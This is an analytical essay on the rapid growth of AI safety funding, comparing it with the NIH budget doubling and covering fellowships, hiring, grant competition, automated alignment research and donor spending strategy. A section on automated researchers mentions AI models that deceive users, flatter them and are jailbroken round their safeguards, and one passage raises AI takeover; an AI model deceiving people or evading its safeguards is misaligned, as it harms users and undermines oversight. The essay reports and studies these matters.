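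The accelerator model gives a rough estimate of how many jobs will be open to fellows. The field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. If it grew by 40% again and 5% of its staff left, it would have about 500 openings, or one for every four or five fellows. If it doubled instead, it would have about 1,150, or one for every two. The true ratio may be better, because some fellows go back to a degree and some do several fellowships. Chris Clay traced 647 former fellows of nine programmes for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. But people who never did a fellowship also compete for these jobs.

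Many more people want to be AI safety fellows than there are places. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the best-known programmes, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026). It has added an autumn cohort and now runs three a year.

MATS has added mentors faster than fellows. It had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its Summer 2025 cohort and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, which would lower the number of fellows per mentor from 1.7 to 1.2. Even at 1.2, a mentor who took part in three cohorts a year would train twelve fellows in under three and a half years, about as many as the PhDs a professor of biomedical engineering trains in a whole career. Few mentors are likely to take part every time, and a fellow needs far less supervision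 than a PhD student. But most fellows can become mentors themselves only if the field keeps growing very fast.

Supervision also limits hiring. For MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money look for people who can work almost alone. Biomedical laboratories, by contrast, wanted as many trainees as they could pay for. People entering AI safety get stuck earlier than biomedical scientists did, when looking for a first job rather than after years as postdocs.

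Job advertisements fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles and 6% (about four jobs) were open to people with little experience. The sample is small, and it misses jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts.

By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, an earlier count covering the years to 2024, found that jobs for people with one to nine years' experience were the most common and had grown the most. Hiring may have become more senior since then, but the two counts also define "junior" differently. 80,000 Hours treats anyone with one to four years' experience as junior, and it too found few jobs for complete beginners.

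So far, most fellows seem to have found work in the field. Clay's preliminary figure is about 80%, but it covers only the third to half of alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS used to report that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni worked on AI safety or security, and it now reports 75% for pre-2026 alumni. Unless MATS changed how it counts, either the 2025 fellows have done worse or some earlier ones have left. These shares are much higher than in biomedicine, where at most 30% of postdocs in the 2000s went on to academic jobs, but they include jobs at companies and in government. The AI safety fellows also looked for work while their field was growing by about 40% a year, much as the NIH fellows Levitt tracked looked for work during the doubling.

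A high placement rate also doesn't prove that the programmes enlarged the field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She points out that a placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have entered it anyway and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many of them were probably already determined to work in AI safety. She suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH grants.

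Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main aim is to get people into AI safety careers faster. He cited Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose founder says it would not exist without MATS. A few such successes could justify a programme's cost. After two years of making grants at Open Philanthropy, Hazell (2025) also argued, in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, that the return on these programmes was surprisingly good. Neither argument shows that there are enough jobs for the typical fellow. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A CV or a reference helps an employer choose between candidates but doesn't add to the number of jobs.

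AI safety therefore already has more aspiring junior researchers than it can employ (high confidence). The surplus should harm each of them less than the biomedical surplus did (moderate confidence), because someone who gives up after a fellowship has lost only months and can usually go back to software. The shortage of senior people may also be easier to fix. A comment on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* summarises interviews about roles such as operations and management. Several interviewees thought that a competent senior professional could in weeks learn enough about AI safety for most of these roles, whereas a junior needs years to gain the experience. The field can therefore hire senior people from other fields instead of training juniors for these roles. Senior researchers are harder to hire this way, because good judgement about research questions takes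 longer to transfer.

### Competition for places and grants

R01 success rates held steady while the NIH's budget was growing and fell when the growth stopped. In AI safety, newcomers already face fierce competition while funding is still increasing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first round of alignment grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its earlier call for systemic safety grants attracted more than 300, according to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

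| Competition | Applications | Awards or places | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH R01-type grants, 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30.2% |
| NIH R01-type grants, 2025 | 42,022 | About 5,460 | 13.0% |
| NIH Challenge Grants, 2009 | About 21,000 | 892 | About 4% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | About 120 | About 5% |
| UK alignment grants, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| UK systemic safety grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |

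Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and puts the range for similar programmes at 1% to 5%.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Freeman and Van Reenen saw applicants hedge with extra applications at the NIH, and doing so takes little extra work in AI safety. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant advised polishing the general answers for MATS and reusing them, since most fellowships ask similar questions. Someone with a 5% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 40% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent. The real chance is lower, because the strongest candidates collect several offers and the weakest get none, but it is still much higher than 5%.

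The same applicant spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on questions set by individual mentors. In summer 2026, 1,059 people reached the stage at which applicants choose mentors, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026). If each of them had spent 22 hours and everyone else the four hours that the general application took, the total would be about 28,000 hours, or 29 working days for each offer. In 2006, R01 applications took between 121 and 242 days of writing per award, but each award paid for several years of research. The fellowship therefore required about ten days of applications per month of research funded, and a four-year R01 between 2.5 and five. The MATS estimate relies on one person's hours in an earlier round, and many people probably spent less.

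The UK's alignment grants show that a funder can reject most applicants without wasting so much time. The institute judged short applications first and invited only 101 people to write full proposals, so it received 1.7 full proposals for each award. By comparison, NIH reviewers handled 4.8 R01 applications per award in 2006.

Low acceptance rates also make selection less reliable. Żurek notes that reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applicants have very little time for each applicant. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and the two people who went on to do best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

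However, Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Programmes that set a fixed standard will leave places empty when too few applicants meet it. This suggests that newcomers compete largely for the attention of mentors, who can choose whom to work with. More money would raise acceptance rates only slowly, because it can't quickly produce more good mentors.

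Rejection may also drive away people the field will want later. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) estimates that every fellowship turns away hundreds or sometimes thousands of applicants, and warns that discouraged candidates may leave AI safety. Its author compared rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that nearly all advised people to reapply, often without telling them whether they had come close.

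Established groups have had a much easier time getting funded. Coefficient's rapid expansion apparently didn't force it to fund worse projects, so a group with a good record probably had better odds than those in the table.

Newcomers to AI safety already face hypercompetition (high confidence). Established groups will probably face it within a year or two if funding stalls (moderate confidence), as biomedical laboratories did after 2003. By then, many current fellows would be running their own projects and applying to the same funders.

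### Pressure towards safe projects

The evidence that the NIH doubling made science more cautious is weak, but there are other reasons to expect AI safety research to narrow, starting with its small number of funders.

If each funder has a 20% chance of liking an unusual idea, the idea has a 67% chance of finding at least one backer among five independent funders of similar size, compared with 20% if there is only one funder. AI safety is somewhere in between, since it has several funders but one of them dominates. Donors who made their fortunes at an AI company might also prefer technical research to campaigns to slow AI down, although nobody yet knows how most of Anthropic's donors will give.

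The UK's funding choices suggest that a large funder can also broaden a field. Its 60 projects cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. Economists at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system intended to have as little agency as possible.

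Another award shows how hard it can be to tell new work from relabelling. Eva Silverstein had already helped develop a method for making AI training more predictable. She and Surya Ganguli then won funding to test it on a larger scale and see whether it helps steer models towards safer behaviour. As with many nanotechnology grants, the method came before the link to the funded field, but the tests are new and might give alignment research a useful tool.

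The boom in training may narrow the field more than funders' tastes do. A fellow needs a project that one person can finish in about three months, and a mentor with several fellows needs several such projects. Berkeley's crowded physics department favoured problems that could be divided up in the 1950s for much the same reason. Teichman found that employers mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on questions set by others. He thinks training people who can set new questions may be worth more to the field, and most of the technical organisations he interviewed expect to value such people more within two years.

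Researchers who have to show results quickly also tend to study what they can easily measure. In AI safety that often means scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined whether these scores measure safety by comparing dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with measures of their general capability, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used to train the model.

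A company could therefore raise its score on such a benchmark by building a bigger model, without doing any safety research, and present the higher score as progress on safety. The study's term for this is safetywashing. A funder who rewarded higher scores could end up paying for improvements that AI companies would have made anyway. Unlike relabelling, safetywashing can mislead even a funder who judges work only by its results.

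The correlation shows that safetywashing is possible but not how often it happens. Some real safety problems shrink as models improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many uses. The study recommends that researchers focus on goals they can separate from general capability. The study appeared in 2024, before the largest increases in funding, so the surge didn't create the weakness, though it gives more people a reason to exploit it.

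AI safety research will probably tilt towards short projects with measurable results while training programmes grow this fast (moderate confidence). Individual researchers may also avoid bold ideas more than they used to, but this is much less certain (low confidence). Testing it would require comparing the subjects and novelty of AI safety papers from before and after the surge.

### Institutions that live from grant to grant

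American universities borrowed for laboratories that they could fill only by winning more grants. An AI safety nonprofit can rent offices and computing power, so it faces less of that risk, but its payroll is more vulnerable. A university whose grants fall can support some staff with tuition or hospital income, while a young nonprofit without such income pays nearly everyone from grants and donations that may not be renewed.

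MATS is among the larger and better-funded training programmes, but it still depends on a few donors. In the report, Teichman thanks Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and writes that without their donations MATS could not run its next programmes or keep staff essential to the report. Investors in Anthropic fund at least two of the three.

MATS already spends a lot for such a young organisation. It offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, that is about $5.2 million a cohort, or $15.6 million a year if it runs three cohorts of that size, not counting housing, offices and staff. Most of this spending is easy to cut, because MATS could halve its next cohort within months, whereas the NIH has to keep paying for grants it awarded in earlier years. But a programme that shrinks abruptly may lose staff and mentors it would need in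 order to grow again.

Other sources of support have proved unreliable. When UK AISI announced its 60 alignment grants in February 2026, it promised applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AI companies are a second source of jobs and training. More than 40% of the first group of fellows in Anthropic's programme joined the company full-time, a far more direct route to a permanent post than most postdocs have. But companies can also withdraw this support quickly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams.

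Growth also strains young organisations. Żurek reports that experienced heads of operations, who run hiring, finance and administration, are particularly scarce, and that an organisation without one may be unable to expand. She describes organisations choosing between junior people who share their aims and experienced people who don't. Freeman and Van Reenen would count the resulting mistakes and delays among adjustment costs.

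Smaller budgets offer some protection. AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never held a grant from a major funder. It has lasted longer than any other programme in Thomas-Walters's audit, but Kidd says its fundraising has largely failed, so its survival doesn't prove that programmes do better without major funders.

If several large donors cut funding at the same time, many AI safety nonprofits would shrink or close within about a year (high confidence). The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how quickly grantees can run into trouble. A long struggle to pay for buildings and debts, like the one universities faced after 2003, is unlikely (high confidence). Strain from rapid growth is probably common already (moderate confidence), but the evidence comes mostly from interviews and anecdotes.

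### AI systems as junior researchers

Biomedical laboratories kept recruiting trainees partly because nobody else could do the experiments as cheaply. AI safety may soon have an alternative to trainees. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI systems that do a kind of research that junior staff often do.

Chen and colleagues chose ten ways in which models fail to behave as people intend, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The automated researchers proposed training methods and data to reduce these failures, tested the results on public benchmarks and used the scores to guide their next attempts. They also had to keep the model about as capable as before, which guards against the confusion between safety and capability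 that *Safetywashing* describes.

The automated researchers found fixes for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods also worked on benchmarks the automated researchers had not seen during their research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had practised on. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and the target, while human researchers closed 20%.

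These results come from the company that makes the AI system, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. The tasks also suited automation because each had a score that a system could raise by trial and error. Deciding which failures matter, or noticing one that no benchmark covers, is a different kind of work. But employers now hire junior researchers to run many variations of an experiment and keep the best.

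Teichman's interviewees expect demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept poor code without noticing its faults. If they are right, automation will widen the gap between the two groups. It could also cause a shortage of senior researchers in the 2030s, when today's juniors would otherwise have reached that level.

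An earlier Anthropic study gives a reason to doubt that demand for researchers will fall. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that alignment had "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". With so many untested ideas, the field may respond to cheaper experiments by running more of them instead of employing fewer people. People still have to choose the questions and check the answers, but a three-month fellowship may not prepare them for that.

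Demand for junior researchers who mainly carry out other people's experiments will probably fall by 2030 (moderate confidence). The total number of jobs could rise or fall (low confidence). In the long run, automation might prevent a surplus of researchers like the one in biomedicine, because mentors who can automate experiments have less reason to recruit trainees as labour. That would not help fellows who finish before programmes adjust.

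### The case that the comparison misleads

One reason to think the NIH comparison is mostly wrong is that AI safety may have little time. Kidd wrote in his exchange with Thomas-Walters that there were probably only a few years left before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that "every MATS cohort counts". If he is right, problems that take a decade to develop hardly matter, and a fast surge is worth some waste because it provides researchers while they can still make a difference.

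The other differences support this view. Training programmes can correct a surplus within a year by admitting fewer people, whereas PhD admissions decisions took six years to show their effects. Fellows who don't find a job can return to software, donors can save for years when money is short, and nobody has to keep a half-empty laboratory open. A funder who slowed down for fear of repeating the 2000s might give up valuable research to avoid damage that would be small.

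Much of this is right, and it is the main reason to expect milder harm to individual careers. But a short deadline makes the shortage of mentors worse. If only a few years remain, experienced researchers' time is the field's scarcest resource, and they would be using it poorly by training people who leave or who need five years to become independent. Urgency is a reason to spend quickly on work that can start now, but not necessarily to train as many newcomers as possible.

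The software industry may also be a less reliable source of other jobs than it looks, as defence contractors were for physicists in 1970. A crash in the value of AI companies would reduce donations to AI safety, jobs at those companies and probably hiring in the rest of the software industry, so fellows would be looking for other work when there was less of it. Automation could also reduce demand for junior programmers.

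The field could run into trouble even without a crash. In the central case of PierreChuzeville's model, it grows by about 49% a year until 2033, when it can use all the money available, and then has to stop growing. If spending per person stayed the same and 5% of staff left each year, openings for newcomers would fall by about 86% in one year, compared with about two-thirds in the five-year doubling example. Fewer jobs would be at stake if the field spent more of the money on computing power and less on people.

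## How fast should funders spend, and how can they soften a fall?

Funders could avoid most of such a drop by letting the field grow slowly from the start. Freeman and Van Reenen drew that lesson from the NIH doubling and advise governments to choose a long-run ratio of research spending to national income and approach it smoothly, instead of aiming to double a budget. In a shorter version for Issues in Science and Technology, they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better, but they don't say when.

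They come closest in an endnote to the longer paper, where they admit to ignoring any advantage of having research sooner, apart from giving later benefits slightly less weight, as is usual. Early findings might, for example, make later research more productive. They reply that such gains must eventually shrink while the costs of faster growth keep rising. That is a good reason not to grow as fast as possible, but it doesn't show that fifteen years is better than five. It also assumes that late research is still worth something, which many people in AI safety doubt. If powerful AI arrives in five years, a safety method discovered in year 12 may be useless.

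### What a deadline changes

If work done after year 5 is worth nothing in the earlier example, where a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, the five-year path produces 8,000 researcher-years of useful work and the fifteen-year path 6,000. But by year 5 the faster path has adjustment costs nine times as high, at 200,000 units against about 22,000. Over the full length of both paths, its costs are three times as high, because the slower path has ten more years of growth to pay for.

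To compare the extra work with the extra cost, let C be the years of research the field loses for each person it adds on the fast path, through mentoring, recruitment and mistakes. The fast path adds 1,000 people by year 5, at a cost of 1,000C. The slow path adds 333 people. It grows a third as fast, so each of them costs a third as much, or 111C in total. The fast path wins if

2,000 > 1,000C − 111C

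which means that C has to be below 2.25 years. The table repeats the calculation for other deadlines.

| Deadline | Extra researcher-years on the fast path | Fast path wins if each added person costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 133 | 0.75 years of research |
| Year 3 | 800 | 1.5 years |
| Year 5 | 2,000 | 2.25 years |
| Year 10 | 4,333 | 5.6 years |
| Year 15 | 5,000 | 7.5 years |

A nearer deadline makes fast hiring harder to justify, because new hires have less time to make up for the resources spent bringing them in. If the deadline is the end of year 5, someone who joins at the start of year 1 can work for five years, while someone who joins at the start of year 5 can work for only one. A funder who expects a deadline should therefore hire early and slow down as it approaches.

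Nobody has measured C for AI safety, but MATS offers a starting point. It spends $43,200 on each fellow's stipend and computing, about a fifth of a researcher-year at $200,000. Applicants together spend roughly another tenth of a year for each offer. If one fellow in three becomes a researcher the field would otherwise have lacked, C is about one year before counting mentors. If each fellow also took a month of a mentor's time, worth five times a junior researcher's, C would reach about 2.25. Under a five-year deadline, the result could go either way, depending mostly on how scarce good mentors are.

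The calculation also gives all researcher-years equal weight. If rapid growth lowered the average quality of the field's work by a quarter, the fast path's 8,000 researcher-years would be worth no more than the slow path's 6,000, even if adjustment cost nothing.

With C at one year, the fast path is about 4,300 researcher-years ahead of the slow path by year 15. This calculation leaves out what happens after growth stops, when scientists rewrite rejected proposals and laboratories lay off staff. The slow path would come out ahead only if these after-effects reduced the larger field's output by more than a fifth in every year from 6 to 15. Sachs found no fall in the number of American papers after 2003, which suggests a smaller loss at the NIH, though paper counts are a weak measure of output. The better argument for slow growth is the harm to people who trained for jobs that disappeared,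 which the calculation also leaves out.

A deadline is a stronger reason to spend quickly than to hire quickly, because money left over afterwards can't help meet it. Donors can buy computing power for existing teams or pay to keep their best researchers, and neither requires many new people.

### The case for spending now

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These figures make the $1 billion in the tally of funders look more plausible than Berger's $2 billion total implied. Either the total has grown since he gave it, or GiveWell's share has shrunk.

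Coefficient thinks money today is worth more than money in two years, mainly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and other donors may soon bring much more money. Organisations need time to hire and plan before either happens.

The need to prepare for new donors is another reason to grow gradually. If far larger sums will arrive in 2028, spending more in 2026 and 2027 turns one jump into several steps. By the earlier formula, spreading a rise over three years cuts the adjustment cost to a third of what it would be in one year. Some grantmakers are raising their spending this year for this purpose, according to *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*.

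But if the new money falls short, early spending will have enlarged the field for nothing and made the later drop worse. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation from July 2026, Berger put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. He thought it plausible that they would spend 10% a year, or $40 billion across all causes, but warned that the range of outcomes was very wide. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replied that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. On $400 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion.

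Others want individual donors to move faster than the large funders. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), written by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't, because elections pass, new researchers need time to learn, and young organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust. It argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. That is probably true of a small donor who helps start an organisation, but it is less true of a large donor, as universities that expanded on NIH money found after 2003.

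### The case for waiting

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson make the opposite case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about research still in progress. They think donors should save most of their money for an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress caused by AI systems speeding up AI research. Investments in AI might grow 10 to 100 times before then. During the explosion, donors could use AI systems instead of hiring people, which would remove the staff shortages that make organisations hard to expand. On this view, donors don't have to spend their money before artificial general intelligence arrives, because money would still be useful afterwards and might buy far more.

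In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their money before the end of 2029. Writing on behalf of the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) argues for 30% to 50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Carol N reasons that most future donors to AI safety already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as the money of a donor who waits. A donor who could supply half of this year's giving might supply only 1% of a later year's, even after a tenfold return. Carol N also objects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe would amount to letting AI take over.

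The 1% figure assumes giving will reach $1 trillion a year, 25 times Berger's rough estimate, and that only a donor's share of the total matters. The point about timing is stronger. Organisations have to build trust and learn what works, and donors need practice at giving large sums. MacAskill concedes that his argument might fail if philanthropy depends on real-world learning that AI can't speed up. Research on Alzheimer's disease took nine years to grow sixfold, even with looser standards, which suggests donors shouldn't count on spending a huge sum well in a year or two.

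The disagreement is partly about what is at stake. Carol N notes in a comment that MacAskill sees a very wide gap between good and merely acceptable futures, so he cares more about shaping the future if humanity survives than about raising its chance of survival. For donors mainly worried about survival, money saved until after a catastrophe is useless.

Simple models give a middle answer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* puts the best rate at 5% a year if powerful AI is about a decade away, which comes to about 16% over the period that MacAskill and Carol N disagree about. Its author admits that the model unrealistically treats money as producing research immediately. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* favours spending more now, but it was written before the collapse of the FTX Foundation, then one of the field's main sources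 of money. That collapse showed that donors can lose their wealth while they wait for the best time to give.

Spending quickly can also waste money or distort the field, and MacAskill and Davidson warn that it could attract grifters. A forum contributor, donychristie, doubts that conventional grantmaking can turn hundreds of billions of dollars into good results, because it is opaque and relies on the views of a few people.

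Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) offers a sensible way to combine these views. Donors should weigh how likely each arrival date for advanced AI is and how much their money could achieve if that date were right. Nobody can be confident of either estimate, so donors shouldn't plan all their spending around one date. For AI safety, the evidence favours increasing funding quickly for proven teams, adding training places more slowly, and saving enough to keep the proven teams going if other donors withdraw (moderate confidence).

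### Reserves and bridge grants

Since the NIH can't save for a bad year, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a "stabilization" payment to each grant. Universities would have to save it and use it to support researchers when budgets level off.

The NIH awarded about $74 billion in research grants from 1999 to 2003. Putting 5% of that into a reserve fund would have saved $3.7 billion. If the purchasing power of grants then fell evenly to 8.2% below its 2003 level by 2007, making up the loss would have cost about $3.8 billion, so the fund would have lasted almost the whole four years. Universities could have used that time to shrink through retirements instead of layoffs, but they would have had 5% less for research during the boom.

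Freeman and Van Reenen say the existing evidence makes it hard to judge how well such a fund would work. Universities might lend against it or find reasons to spend it early, and Congress might treat a large balance as proof that researchers need less money.

A bridge grant supports a single team between one grant and the next. Gutenkunst's university in Arizona did this informally by lending him money until his NIH renewal arrived. The loan worked because the renewal came through. When a whole field's funding has fallen permanently, bridge grants only postpone layoffs, although a planned delay gives people time to find other work.

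A private funder can do the same with its own reserve. If a funder that gives $100 million a year lost all its income, it could use a $100 million reserve to pay out $67 million the next year and $33 million the year after. The reserve has to be in something other than AI shares, or it will shrink just when grantees need it. Saving delays some research, which is harmful when the deadline is short. A reserve of one year's giving is a reasonable compromise for a large donor, and small donors can leave saving to the large ones.

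### Endowments and longer commitments

An endowment gives an organisation the most protection, because the organisation can live on the returns. But at a payout of 5% a year, a nonprofit that spends $10 million a year needs a $200 million endowment. It would spend only $50 million in five years, so for anyone who expects a deadline by then, most of the gift would be wasted.

Multi-year grants provide less security but cost much less. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Such grants let an organisation hire people who wouldn't leave a secure job for a one-year post. They also make it harder for the funder to change its mind. Each year, for example, earlier commitments take up most of the NIH's grant money.

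The timing of grants matters as well as their length. If every organisation received a three-year grant in 2026, all would need renewal in 2029, and a crash that year would hit them together. A funder that renews a third of its grants each year spreads that risk. Paying each grant in full at the start protects grantees further. The NIH's shift towards upfront payment reduced the number of new grants, but a donor with spare savings doesn't face that trade-off.

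Donors can also give money irrevocably to independent foundations with fixed constitutions, an option MacAskill and Davidson discuss as a way to keep donors from drifting away from their original aims. Anthropic's founders could do this with part of their pledge. They would give up the freedom to respond to new evidence with that money, but grantees could plan on funding that is now only a stated intention.

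### Permanent posts in place of trainees

A laboratory that runs on four trainees at a time, each staying five years, trains 24 people over thirty years. If it replaced two of the trainee positions with permanent staff scientists, it would train 12, reducing the surplus of trained scientists while keeping the same number of workers.

Good Science Project's *Bringing Greater Balance to the Force (the Biomedical Scientific Workforce, that is)* (2022) reports that American universities award a little over 8,000 biomedical doctorates a year, but that in 2020 the NIH gave first R01-type grants to only 1,412 early-stage scientists, about 17% as many. The gap is narrower than it looks, because many graduates don't want a professorship.

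Staff scientists cost more than trainees and expect to stay, so a laboratory with many of them is at greater risk when a grant ends. Neither Freeman and Van Reenen nor the Good Science Project cites a trial of shifting from trainees to staff scientists. During a surge, this shift would work best with multi-year funding.

In AI safety, the equivalent is to fund more jobs and fewer fellowships. Stipends and computing for three MATS cohorts of 120 cost about $15.6 million a year, enough for 78 full-time posts at $200,000 each. Employers use fellowships to find people, so replacing all of them would be foolish. Moving some of the money to jobs would still help former fellows who can't find one, provided that senior researchers have time to supervise them.

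### Preference for early-career applicants

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a grant pays for research and also trains the scientist who wins it. A younger scientist has more years left to use that training, so a funder should prefer them to an equally good older one. Jacob and Lefgren found that R01s helped scientists under 45 more than older ones, which supports this.

The NIH trimmed continuing grants by 2.35% in 2006 to pay for more new investigators, and first-time awards rose from 1,384 that year to 1,663 in 2007, close to the 2003 figure. Since 2017, it has given priority to early-stage applicants. In 2025 their success rate was almost as high as that of established scientists, but it had fallen by more than a third in two years, so the priority did not protect them from a general fall.

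*Supercharging Biomedical Science at the National Institutes of Health*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes reserving 5% of the NIH's outside research money for early-career scientists, who would compete only with one another. That was roughly $1.7 billion a year when the memo appeared. Reserving money this way takes grants from older scientists, who resist it.

A deadline removes much of the reason to prefer younger researchers. If research matters only for the next five years, a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old have the same time to use what they learn, and the older one can also train others. AI safety donors with short deadlines should therefore worry less about age than the NIH does.

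### Limits on support per investigator

If a laboratory's third grant produces less than its first, a funder could get more research by capping what each scientist receives. Wahls describes how the NIH tried this in May 2017, when its director, Francis Collins, announced that no investigator could hold more than the equivalent of three R01s. He expected the cap to free enough money for about 1,600 new awards. A month later the NIH dropped it and substituted the early-career scheme, which aimed to support up to 2,000 more investigators over five years and took nothing from the largest laboratories.

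Wahls endorses the view that a few powerful, well-funded scientists killed the cap while its supporters stayed quiet. He thinks the cap was too weak, because only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year held more than three grants. He instead proposes a minimum of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000 a year, which he calculates would pay for about 10,500 more investigators at $400,000 each.

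The benefit of a cap is less certain than Wahls's figures suggest. He cites estimates that a first R01 yields about five papers and a third only one more, and infers that moving money from third grants to first ones would greatly raise output. But Jacob and Lefgren found a much smaller gain for applicants near the funding line, the people a cap would help. A cap would still spread opportunities and reduce the damage when one large laboratory loses its funding.

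Some institutes use a gentler method. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences offers a longer, more flexible grant to scientists who agree to take no other research money from the institute.

Limits on soft money would instead restrain universities. If grants could pay at most half of a professor's salary, a university would have to cover the rest from other income, which would limit how many professors it could hire. It would grow less in a boom and have less to cut afterwards, but poorer universities would hire fewer scientists. The rule would suit AI safety badly because young nonprofits have no tuition income to make up the difference. Capping one donor's share of a nonprofit's budget would leave a similar gap until there are more donors.

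### Partial lotteries

Reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, so in a partial lottery they fund only the few outstanding ones directly, reject the weak ones and draw at random among the rest. Applicants then have less reason to spend weeks on small improvements, although an easier competition might also attract more applicants.

A lottery also lets funders find out what their money achieves, because chance alone decides who gets it. Suppose MATS shortlisted 400 of its 2,200 applicants, accepted the 60 strongest and drew the other 60 places by lot from the remaining 340. It could then compare the 60 fellows chosen by lot with the 280 people who lost the draw. Thomas-Walters found no such comparison group in any training programme she audited.

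The Federation of American Scientists recommends experimenting with lotteries and other ways of awarding grants, and says the NIH has never rigorously assessed its own funding schemes. It estimates that randomised trials of several methods would cost about $250,000 a year for five years, which is tiny compared with the spending they would inform. Private funders could start sooner because they don't need permission. The Federation also suggests giving each reviewer a few "golden tickets", each of which would fund a proposal even if other reviewers dislike it. This would help bold ideas that one low score can rule out.

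### More grantmakers

Funders complain most about having too few people to judge grants, and hiring more would address this. Coefficient Giving (2026) advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists in the spring and described itself as "acutely capacity-constrained". Freeman and Van Reenen likewise suggest that public agencies hire more programme officers to cope with repeated applications.

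Coefficient has also simplified its procedures, so a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case it approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. According to *we need unhobbled donors*, good projects often wait three to six months, so the change could make a real difference. But less checking makes mistakes more likely, and it will take years to learn whether the fast grants were good.

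Hiring grantmakers has better evidence behind it than most of these remedies, since Coefficient's technical grants grew with its team and apparently lost little value. The main drawback is that experienced researchers who become grantmakers stop doing research, in a field already short of them.

Adding staff at one funder wouldn't make the field less dependent on it. Coefficient Giving wants other donors to fund the field too, and says it can usually recommend grants to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as its main funder's marginal grants. Some of those grants go to groups that the main funder is badly placed to support.

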